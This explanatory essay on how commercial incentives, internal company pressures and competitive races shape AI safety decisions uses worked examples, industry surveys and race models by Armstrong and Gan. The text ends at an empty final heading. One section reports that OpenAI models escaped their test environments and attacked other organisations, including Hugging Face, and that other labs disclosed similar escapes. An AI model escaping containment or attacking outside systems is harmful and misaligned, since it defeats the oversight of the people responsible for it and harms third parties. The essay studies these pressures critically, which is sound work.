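# Developer Incentives in Ethical AI Development, and What Could Substitute for Removing Them

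## What developer incentives are and when they conflict with ethics

AI developers are the organisations that build AI models, together with the leaders, employees and investors whose choices direct them. Most of the large ones are companies. Developers gain when they release a product early, win customers from a rival or keep people using a service for longer, and pursuing these gains produces a good deal of useful work. But developers can also get the same gains by cutting a safety test short, taking data without consent or keeping quiet about a fault. Some people who study this problem think AI development cannot be ethical until society removes such gains. Others think ownership rules, liability for harm, regulation, audits, professional norms or agreements between rivals could make developers act ethically even with the gains in place.

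### Incentives, motives and constraints

An incentive is a gain or loss that a person or organisation can expect from a choice. The gain or loss may be in money, market share, status, control of a company or government contracts. Incentives differ from motives, which are what people care about, because an incentive belongs to the situation and stays the same whoever is choosing. A constraint, such as a law, a contract or a shortage of computer chips, limits which choices are available. In practice the distinction between constraints and incentives blurs, since a company that can break a law and pay the fine may treat the fine as another cost.

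Ethical development means building and releasing AI in a way that meets a stated standard on harm, fairness, honesty and consent. Writers define this standard differently. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, calls a system responsibly developed if most people would tolerate its risks, given the severity of the possible harms, and would accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. The economist Anton Korinek relies only on values that a vast majority of people share. Neither test yields a number, and two honest people could apply the same test to the same model and disagree.

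A misaligned incentive rewards a developer for a choice that falls below the stated standard. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A head of product may sincerely want two more months of testing before a launch, but her company would still lose sales during the delay. If she delays anyway, she and her company bear the consequences, and she has to justify the lost sales to people who may not share her concerns. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described a similar pressure in September 2026. Speaking personally, he said that the people building AI think it "could cause human extinction", and he named commercial pressure among the reasons their companies continue regardless, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This is one employee's account of his industry,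 though he is well placed to give it.

Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gives several reasons why good motives don't prevail more often. People care about others, but mostly about those close to them, and they apply laxer standards to harms spread thinly across humanity. Prices are also clear and one-dimensional, while ethical values are many-sided and hard to compare, so people tend to decide by price. The most troubling reason is that people differ in their values, and those who feel the least conflict about a profitable but questionable activity are the most likely to take it up. When a scrupulous person declines, the opportunity therefore remains for someone else.

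Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if profit were their only motive, because this gives a worst case to analyse, but they do not find that assumption plausible. Companies consist of people who care what their products do, and motives other than profit usually push companies towards more care. Askell and colleagues also worry that describing companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so.

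### Who responds to what

Investors respond to returns. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% in a day in the last week of October 2026, losing $500 billion in value. Revenue from Google's cloud business had more than doubled, but total revenue and earnings were below forecasts. The fall had nothing to do with safety, so it doesn't prove that investors would punish a delay for testing in the same way, but it does show executives how much value a company can lose by disappointing the market. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, argues that companies with very high valuations are under pressure to keep offering better models to justify them.

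Leaders respond to market position and influence as well as to wealth. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to any money, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before it sold shares. Influence can tempt well-meaning people more than money does. A leader who believes her company is the most careful in the industry has a reason to keep it ahead, which may require the same haste she dislikes in others.

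Employees respond to pay and promotion, and so to whatever their company's promotion rules reward. States respond to military and economic advantage. President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in a post that Mills quotes, and a government that believes this can penalize a developer for keeping to its own standard. Anthropic refused to allow the US military all lawful uses of its models, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case.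 Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The refusal was costly to the company, whether or not the government is right about who should decide on lawful military uses.

### The money at stake

These incentives have grown very large. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the IPO record of $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX had set in June. That price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Its value briefly passed $2 trillion the next morning, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

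OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it announced that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By early November, investors were reportedly putting in another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). But OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, no higher than two months before, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A company in that position has a stronger reason than usual to release its next product soon.

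Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure for a year earlier. That is roughly $185 million a day. Delaying a model would put only part of that revenue at risk, since customers would keep paying for existing models, but even a small part becomes a large sum over a few weeks of testing.

Developers and their backers also have to earn back what they spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that, as of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, though not all of it is for AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the filing, estimates that Anthropic alone has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. Commitments of that size act as incentives because the companies have to pay whether or not the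 next model is ready.

### Release now or wait: an example

Suppose a firm has a new model nearly ready. Releasing it now would earn the firm $100 million. Waiting for the safety tests to finish would earn it $90 million, because rivals would pick up some customers in the meantime. Early release also adds a one-in-ten chance of a $300 million harm. Multiplying the harm by its probability gives an expected harm of $30 million. The firm bears $5 million of this through refunds, lawsuits and lost reputation. The other $25 million is an external cost, meaning harm from the developer's choice that falls on others and that the developer does not pay for.

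The firm releases because releasing is worth 100 − 5 = 95 to it and waiting is worth 90. Counting all the harm, releasing is worth 100 − 30 = 70 and waiting is still worth 90. The firm gains 5 by releasing, but everyone taken together is 20 worse off.

Let *g* be the extra gain from early release (here 10), *h* the total added harm (here 30) and *b* the part of that harm that the firm bears (here 5). The firm benefits from early release when *g* is greater than *b*, but early release makes things worse overall when *g* is less than *h*. The incentive is therefore misaligned when *b* < *g* < *h*. If the added harm were only 8, early release would be the better choice even with every loss counted, at 92 against 90, and the firm's incentive would be aligned with the overall outcome.

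Both the numbers in this example and the decision to add them up are open to dispute. The extra 10 depends on there being an advantage to releasing first. Askell and colleagues concede that there may not be one, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that latecomers often do better. The example also leaves out anything that outsiders gain from having the model sooner. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, stress that inventors capture only part of the value of a breakthrough. If early release brought other people benefits worth more than 20, the total would favour release. Adding up the numbers also applies one particular ethical standard, which weighs harms against gains. Someone whose standard is consent might object to imposing the harm of 25 on people who never agreed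 to it, whatever the total.

The 25 is also hard to find outside a textbook. Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, looked for it in Anthropic's prospectus, the document describing what investors are buying. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) observes that the company lists catastrophe, job losses and rogue AI agents, but only as possible costs to Anthropic. In the terms of the example, investors read about the 5. His own 103-entry register of AI harms starts from the people harmed, such as a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and a Kenyan worker with the traumatic job of labelling toxic content. Few of them had consented or got anything in return. The criticism is a little harsh, since the legal purpose of a prospectus is to warn investors. But Chakravorti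 points out that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by its charter balance shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects, and he proposes a separate document for those people.

### Four ways to change the decision

Four responses would each lead the firm in the example to wait.

| Response | Value of releasing now, to whoever decides | Value of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
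| Take away the extra gain of 10 | 90 − 5 = 85 | 90 |
| Charge the firm for the other 25 of harm | 100 − 30 = 70 | 90 |
| Forbid release before the tests finish | not allowed | 90 |
| Put in charge someone who counts the whole harm | 100 − 30 = 70 | 90 |

Only taking away the extra gain is *removal*, because it eliminates the reward for the unethical choice. The other three are *substitutes*, which produce the same conduct as removal would while the original gain still exists. In all three, early release would still bring in 100.

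Two of the rows have the same arithmetic, but the situations differ. A firm that has to pay for all the harm will wait out of self-interest, provided that it can pay and somebody has measured the harm correctly. With a new person in charge, the firm still makes 95 by going ahead and 90 by waiting, so she gives up 5 for the sake of outsiders each time she waits, and shareholders may eventually replace her. Under a prohibition, the firm can still gain that 5 by evading the rule.

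Once the extra gain is removed, the firm waits only because it bears 5 of the harm. If it bore none, both options would be worth 90 to it, and removing the gain would not give it a reason to wait.

Economists have long sorted remedies along similar lines. Korinek remarks that external costs would stop being a problem if individuals simply followed society's ethical values instead of market prices, which is the hope behind changing who is in charge. Failing that, governments can limit the harmful activity, tax it, or issue tradable permits for it. He notes that all of these require a political choice about how much weight to give the harm, which in the example means deciding that the figure is 30. Bryan and Teodoridis list restrictions in advance, withdrawal of a product from the market, and liability for harm, and argue that in principle any of them can bring private incentives into line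 with what society wants. Which one works best depends on how much the regulator knows about benefits and risks at the time, which may be rather little when the technology is changing fast.

### Where incentives already favour careful conduct

If misaligned incentives arise so easily, we might expect unsafe products to be more common than they are. The abstract of a talk, *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, examines why firms in other private markets don't cut corners on safety more often, if competition leads AI developers to do so. It argues that market pressure, liability law and regulation usually give firms enough reason to make safe products.

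The market part works through customers, who will refuse an unsafe product or pay less for it if they can tell it from a safe one. A firm that expects to deal with such customers for years also has a reputation to protect. AI developers have many buyers of this kind. Anthropic counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and a bank or drug company that builds its daily work on a model loses money when the model fails. In the example, if such customers would pay 6 more for a fully tested model, the firm would earn 96 by waiting and 95 by not waiting, so it would wait with no outside help. Bryan and Teodoridis suggest that competition can even produce safety as a by-product, because firms trying to sell the best coding assistant may develop models that people can control more precisely. But commercial usefulness and safety overlap only partly,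 since an assistant that follows instructions exactly is also useful to a thief.

Customers create the opposite incentive when safeguards interrupt their work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compared how the two companies presented new models as they prepared to sell shares. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate activity and slow or stop users' tasks. Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Customers have reason to welcome such a drop whether it comes from a more accurate filter, which would serve everyone, or from a looser one.

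Buyers also reward only the care they can see, because they cannot pay less for a riskier product if they do not know about the risk. Askell and colleagues point out that passengers cannot judge the safety of aviation software, and that machine-learning models are at least as hard to assess from outside, partly because even experts struggle to explain a neural network's decisions.

Some of the people at risk are not buyers. The possible brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 cars in 2018 also endangered pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. Facial recognition is a clearer example, because the customer may be the one who misuses it, to track people or suppress their political speech. A company might want to build in safeguards but find that they cost more than they return unless courts hold it liable or rules bind its competitors. Microsoft, which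 sold the technology, reached that conclusion about its own market in 2018 and asked for regulation.

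## How incentives affect decisions inside AI companies

In the release example, the firm compared $95 million with $90 million as if it were one person. In a real company, several people share that decision, and most of them see a target, a deadline or a performance review rather than those figures.

### From a revenue target to a launch date

Suppose an AI company's chief executive has promised investors a certain revenue for the year, and can only keep the promise if the new model is on sale by June. The head of product sets a launch date of 1 June. The product manager, who coordinates work on the model, plans backwards from that date and gives the safety testers four weeks, although they asked for six. Her next promotion depends on what she launches. In the fourth week, one of the testers tells her he needs more time. She could take his request to the head of product, who would have to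 take it to the chief executive, who would have to explain the delay to investors. Instead, she asks him whether he has found anything wrong. He has found nothing so far, but he hasn't finished testing. The launch goes ahead.

Nobody in this example decided to sell an unsafe model. The chief executive may never hear about the missing two weeks, and the tester may not know about the promise to investors. But the tester knows how the product manager treated his request, so he may not make another.

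The product manager's stakes also differ from the firm's. Early release earns the firm an extra $10 million and exposes it to $5 million of expected harm. She gets a promotion from the launch and loses nothing if the model causes harm a year later, when she may be working somewhere else. She could therefore favour early release even where the firm would do better to wait. If the firm had to bear $12 million of the expected harm, releasing early would be worth $88 million to it and waiting $90 million, but her promotion would still depend on the launch. A penalty on the company would change her decision only if the company then changed what it rewards.

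Accounts from real companies match much of this description. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) found that staff who check AI products for unfairness or privacy problems often have to work within timelines and budgets that product teams set. Leaders push back when the checks would cost money or delay a launch. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) quotes a product manager who wanted a promotion but could not release a product: "Promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff."

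David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 model releases at OpenAI, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company rushed from one launch to the next without the caution he thought necessary, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error".

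### The multitask problem

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why rewards of this kind can do damage even when the employee is conscientious. In their model, a worker has several duties, and her employer can measure only some of them. On a flat salary, she puts some effort into all of them out of interest or professional pride. If the employer then adds a reward for a measurable duty, an hour spent on it becomes worth more to her, and because her time and attention are limited, she takes that hour from a duty that nobody measures. In the classic example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to drill pupils for the test and spend less time encouraging curiosity.

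A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose the product manager has 40 hours a week to divide between preparing the launch and thinking about how the product might hurt people. She finds both worthwhile, but each becomes less interesting the more of it she does. The next hour of either task is worth $40 to her, minus $1 for every hour she has already spent on that task in the week. On a flat salary she gives 20 hours to each. Now her employer adds a reward worth *r* dollars for each hour of launch work. If *s* is her hours on safety and *d* her hours on the launch, she shifts time until the next hour is worth the same on both:

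40 − *s* = 40 − *d* + *r*

Since *s* + *d* = 40, this gives *s* = (40 − *r*)/2. Although she cares about safety as much as before, a reward of $20 an hour cuts her safety work from 20 hours to 10, and a reward of $40 an hour ends it.

Her employer can't observe careful thinking, so it can't restore the balance by rewarding safety work as much as launches. It will probably reward something countable instead, such as completed checklists, and she will focus on that. Alternatively, the employer could weaken the launch reward. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a flat salary can be the best contract when a duty that isn't measured is essential, even though the worker then puts less effort into the measured one. A flat salary would remove the financial incentive for speed from the employee making the decision, though the company would still gain from it.

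The employer could also give the safety work to separate staff who have no launch targets. Many AI companies now have such staff. This protects the hours set aside for safety work, but someone whose reward depends on the launch date still sets that date.

The simple form of the model leaves out cases where safety work makes a launch easier, such as when an early test exposes a fault that would have taken weeks to repair later. In those cases, a reward for launching would also encourage some testing. This helps most with faults that would show up before the launch, and least with harms that appear slowly or fall on people who never use the product.

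Deng and colleagues report evidence that fits the prediction about checklists. Some companies judge employees partly on how well they document model evaluations, which has kept people doing tedious work that used to depend on volunteers. Practitioners also worry that documentation is becoming a box-ticking exercise. The researchers were not testing Holmström and Milgrom's model, and a shortage of time could lead to the same box-ticking even without rewards for documentation.

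### What people in the industry report

The widest survey of this research, an August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who do "responsible AI" work in industry, which includes work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. The studies were published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Teams are understaffed and some members burn out. Others move to projects with better resources, which leaves fewer people to object. Startups have more trouble than large companies because they are often struggling to survive.

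The same review also records progress. In the earlier studies, a few enthusiasts tested for unfairness when it occurred to them or after a public embarrassment. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist staff, regular procedures and purpose-built software. Competition in AI increased over those years, so commercial pressure evidently did not stop companies from expanding this work, though it may have limited what the new staff could change.

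Practitioners named four things that could persuade their leaders to give more support:

- tools and procedures that make the work take less effort
- the prospect of long-term profit and a better reputation
- customers who ask for it
- regulation, whether already in force or on the way

Each of these makes careful work cheaper or more profitable, or makes neglecting it more costly, and none is a moral argument. Long-term profit is among the most common arguments practitioners make to their leaders, but several of the studies warn against relying on it. Companies that adopt fairness tools to look good may use them for publicity without addressing the harm, and some act ethically only where it suits the business. The warning also seems logically right to me, because a leader persuaded to support safety by its profitability has a reason to stop when it isn't profitable.

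Regulation has a stronger effect, particularly in companies that already have large legal departments, but it can still lead companies to comply only in appearance. Studies of finance, healthcare and recruitment found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skill to do it.

To study the people who run product launches, Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management jobs, most of them in the US, Britain and Canada. The interviewees described a conflict between results that their employers measure, such as shipping and growth, and vaguer long-term aims such as preventing harm. But in the survey, only 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using AI responsibly, while 77% said it was unclear what responsible use meant. Respondents may underrate the influence of rewards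 they have grown used to.

About 80% of respondents had taken at least one responsible step, usually one that needed few resources. About 47% had considered or protected data privacy, but only 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Respondents whose companies offered clear incentives for responsible use were more likely to report audits, bias tests and adversarial testing. For privacy and transparency measures, the link with incentives was too weak to distinguish from chance. This may be because one person can protect a customer's data without asking anybody, while an audit needs a budget and scheduled time.

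Smith and colleagues write that having a company policy on generative AI made adversarial testing about 14 times more likely. Their figure of 14.44 is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, the ratio would imply that about 43% of people with one did, which is between eight and nine times the share. A single survey also can't show whether the policy caused the testing, because a company that worries about its products may well adopt both.

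Other employees often think product managers decide whether ethical concerns will hold up a product. The managers themselves looked to senior leaders or colleagues. One said he trusted that colleagues had already approved the tool he was using. If every group believes the decision belongs to another group, an objection can pass through many people without reaching anyone who feels responsible for it.

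These findings come mostly from companies that use AI, including manufacturers and retailers, so conditions at the few companies that build the most powerful models could be better or worse. Fewer than half of the survey respondents called themselves product managers. Google funded the research, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees but had no access to their answers.

### How large is the effect?

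Interviews are a good way to find out that a pressure exists, but a poor way to measure its effects. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Some interview studies are much smaller. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation based on interviews with nine practitioners, reports that organisations put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection. Nine interviews can establish that this happens where those practitioners work, but not how many tests were shortened as a result or how many of those tests would have found a problem.

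People who agree to an interview may also be unrepresentative. Employees frustrated with their employer have reason to volunteer, which would exaggerate the problem, while those afraid of losing their jobs have reason to stay quiet, which would hide it. A better study would compare how many tests similar teams skipped with and without bonuses tied to launch dates. Companies have the records for this comparison, but outsiders seldom see them.

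### Ethics washing and ethics without authority

A company under pressure both to look responsible and to move fast can adopt ethical language or set up an ethics team without letting either change its decisions. Critics call this ethics washing. A statement of principles, for example, takes few resources and delays nothing. But it is ethics washing only if the company would have acted the same way without it, which is hard for an outsider to establish.

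*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, January 2026) examined references to ethics in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. The articles from 2024 mentioned ethics 7 times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times. OpenAI labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 used the word "ethics" in the text.

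The word counts don't establish Wilfley and colleagues' conclusion that the company engaged in significant ethics washing. A company that hardly ever mentions ethics is an odd example of using ethical language for show, unless it now uses "safety" for the same purpose. To judge that, we would need to know whether its safety staff changed any decisions, and the research did not examine decisions. The labels are better evidence, since most of the articles barely discuss what the labels lead readers to expect. The word counts also need careful reading, as the researchers recognise, because "policy" peaked in 2017 as a technical term in reinforcement learning for the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

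An ethics team can also lose its influence even if the company created it in good faith. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, calls this ethics suppression. He distinguishes it from ethics washing because the problem lies in how a company makes decisions, regardless of what it tells the public. A review board may still meet while its deadlines get shorter, its advice becomes optional and responsibility is spread across departments. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company documents, public statements, journalism and academic work. He found that all four had visible ethics structures, but that these had less power over decisions than their visibility suggested. His examples include Google's break with the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and the departures of safety researchers from OpenAI.

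Frimpong's distinction is more useful than his test of it. He chose four companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes over ethics, so all of them already showed the supposed cause and signs of the supposed effect. He included no company under light pressure for comparison. He found little visible conflict at Microsoft but still treated the company as evidence that mature safeguards come under strain, and it is hard to see what finding there would have counted against his theory. He acknowledges the limits of working alone and only from public sources, and he presents the result as a framework for later research.

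### The warnings at OpenAI

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives because they feared the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during capability tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed, according to the fuller text that Business Standard (2026) carried under the same title. Months after the email, in 2026, the models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

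OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company is committed to safety, takes every report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also said the company needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI research, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story. The company could take concerns seriously in general and still have dismissed this one.

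The Times saw the employees' messages, so the warning is well documented, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from two unnamed people. The exchange is valuable because the executives reportedly gave the release schedule as their reason, which researchers could only infer from a survey. It doesn't show that better monitoring would have prevented the attacks. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes, and accidents can happen without anyone ignoring a warning. Newspapers are also far more likely to report a warning if a disaster follows, and we don't know how many other warnings OpenAI's executives received, how many they acted on and how many proved groundless.

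Money may not be the whole explanation either. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). The company had no ChatGPT revenue to protect then, though it may already have been in a hurry for other reasons. The incentives also changed once the failures were public. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1, and on 2 November it announced a "security sprint" with outside researchers (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026).

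How companies treat employees who object is harder to establish, because the two sides usually give different accounts. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator.

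Both accounts could be partly true, and no public evidence settles the matter. But incentives depend on what people expect, and those still at the company have to guess what would happen if they objected. The three warned that their firing was already making former colleagues more reluctant to speak. Korbak said that a manager's explanation was only spoken and gave no details of what he had said or when. Clear written reasons would have left his colleagues with less to guess.

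## How competition shifts effort from safety to speed

The $10 million that the firm in the release example would lose by waiting depends on what its rivals do. It would lose little if they also waited for their tests to finish, but might lose more if they rushed. Each company has to guess what the others will do. A launch date that looks like one executive's choice may therefore largely reflect pressure from rivals, which a more careful executive would also face.

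This kind of competition is a race in which developers are rewarded for arriving before their rivals, so each has a reason to spend less on safety. Researchers have built formal models of AI races since at least 2013, and several more appeared in 2026. They use these models to work out what developers would do given certain aims and information, which makes it easier to find the assumption that a conclusion depends on. The models do not measure what companies actually do.

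### An early model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

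Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, and that all *n* teams have chosen the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The team has no reason to cut further once the gain equals the cost:

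*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

Suppose *μ*, which measures how much skill affects who wins, and *e*, which measures how much teams mind losing, are both 1. Two teams would then choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster would be 50%. With five teams, it would be 80%. If *e* were halved, two teams would choose full safety. A larger *μ* also reduces the danger, because cutting safety helps a team little when skill mostly decides who wins.

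Sharing more information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the model's formulas give a risk of zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But the teams in this model choose their safety once and can't respond to each other afterwards. Information is more useful when they can respond, so these results alone don't justify secrecy.

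### Three developers and a shared risk

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines how much faster developers go when they race than they would under a common rule that limits all of them at once. In the model, three developers pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses a fixed 5% of its computing for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. The more it uses for capability research, the sooner it reaches the end of the period.

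If any of the three developers loses control of an AI, the catastrophe wipes out all three's future profits. Slowing down lets safety researchers learn more before each stronger model arrives, but it also exposes the world to already dangerous models for longer. In Gan's main scenario, the extra learning matters more, so delay makes the takeoff safer.

Gan measures the danger by adding the monthly risks into a total hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a total hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75%. The "value of a month", *V*, is the amount by which the total hazard falls if all the developers take one month longer. A *V* of 8% means the total hazard falls by 0.08, which would lower a 75% probability of catastrophe to about 73%.

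The reward for speed is a prize representing commercial leadership. Arriving first improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it, since customers can switch to a later model. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by e^*κ*. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075, so a developer that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

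### What a month's delay costs

Suppose each developer's business will be worth $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, and the prize is worth another $300 billion. These amounts are invented, but they keep Gan's proportions, in which the prize is half of everything at stake. With a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, each developer expects $200 billion.

One developer now considers slowing down enough to arrive a month later. At Gan's monthly discount rate of 0.25%, the delay reduces the present value of its expected payoff by $0.5 billion. The delay also gives its rivals an extra month to arrive first, which lowers its chance of the prize from 33.3% to about 31.7% and costs it another $5 billion. The total cost is $5.5 billion, or 2.75% of its expected payoff.

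In return, the month of delay makes a catastrophe less likely, but it lowers the total hazard by only *V*/3, because the developer controls one of three projects that each produce a third of that hazard. The developer will accept the delay only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, so *V* must be at least 8.25%.

The same reasoning works for any number of developers. Let *N* be the number of developers, *r* the discount rate and *π* the prize's share of everything at stake. A month's delay costs a developer *r* through discounting and *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* through worse odds of the prize, both as fractions of what it expects. It gains *V*/*N* through lower hazard. It therefore waits if

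*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

If a common rule delays all three developers by a month, their odds of winning the prize don't change. Each loses only the 0.25% from discounting, and the hazard falls by the whole of *V*, so all three would agree to the delay whenever *V* is at least 0.25%. The hurdle in a race is 33 times as high, so racing developers turn down many months of delay that would leave all three better off.

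### What slows the race in Gan's model

The hurdle determines how far developers slow down, and so how dangerous the takeoff is. Gan works out the result for four situations:

| Situation | Hurdle, % a month | Computing spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three developers race | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| They race for the prize, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
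| The prize goes to a random developer, however fast it was | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule sets the same research share for all three | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Awarding the prize at random removes the incentive to race, because speed no longer improves a developer's odds of winning. The common rule is a substitute for removing the incentive. A developer could still improve its odds by getting ahead, but the rule forbids it. In this model the substitute works better than removal, because even when speed doesn't earn the prize, each developer ignores how its restraint benefits the other two and so goes somewhat faster than all three would like.

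The prize and the uncounted harm also make each other worse. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard it adds is three times as responsive to every private gain from speed, including the prize, as one that counts all of it. Removing the prize contest therefore lowers the risk by 63 percentage points if nothing else has changed first, but by only 27 points if developers already count the full hazard. The share of the risk attributed to the prize thus depends on which problem is fixed first.

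One developer acting alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under a common rule. Even that reduction isn't guaranteed. When the prize is small compared with the rest of the business, rivals may respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

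Telling developers to do more safety research also helps much less if they can still choose their speed. When Gan raises the safety share from 5% to 25% for everyone, the developers race harder, and the probability falls only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it is 4%. Gan argues from this result that the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary pledge on safety controls, would not slow the race.

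The 6% comes from a very strict rule, under which developers would put almost none of their computing into capability research and the takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18. They would complete the takeoff only because Gan assumes that their computing doubles every six months, making it nearly 3,000 times as large by the end. If a shared rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the best one would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

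### How much the numbers mean

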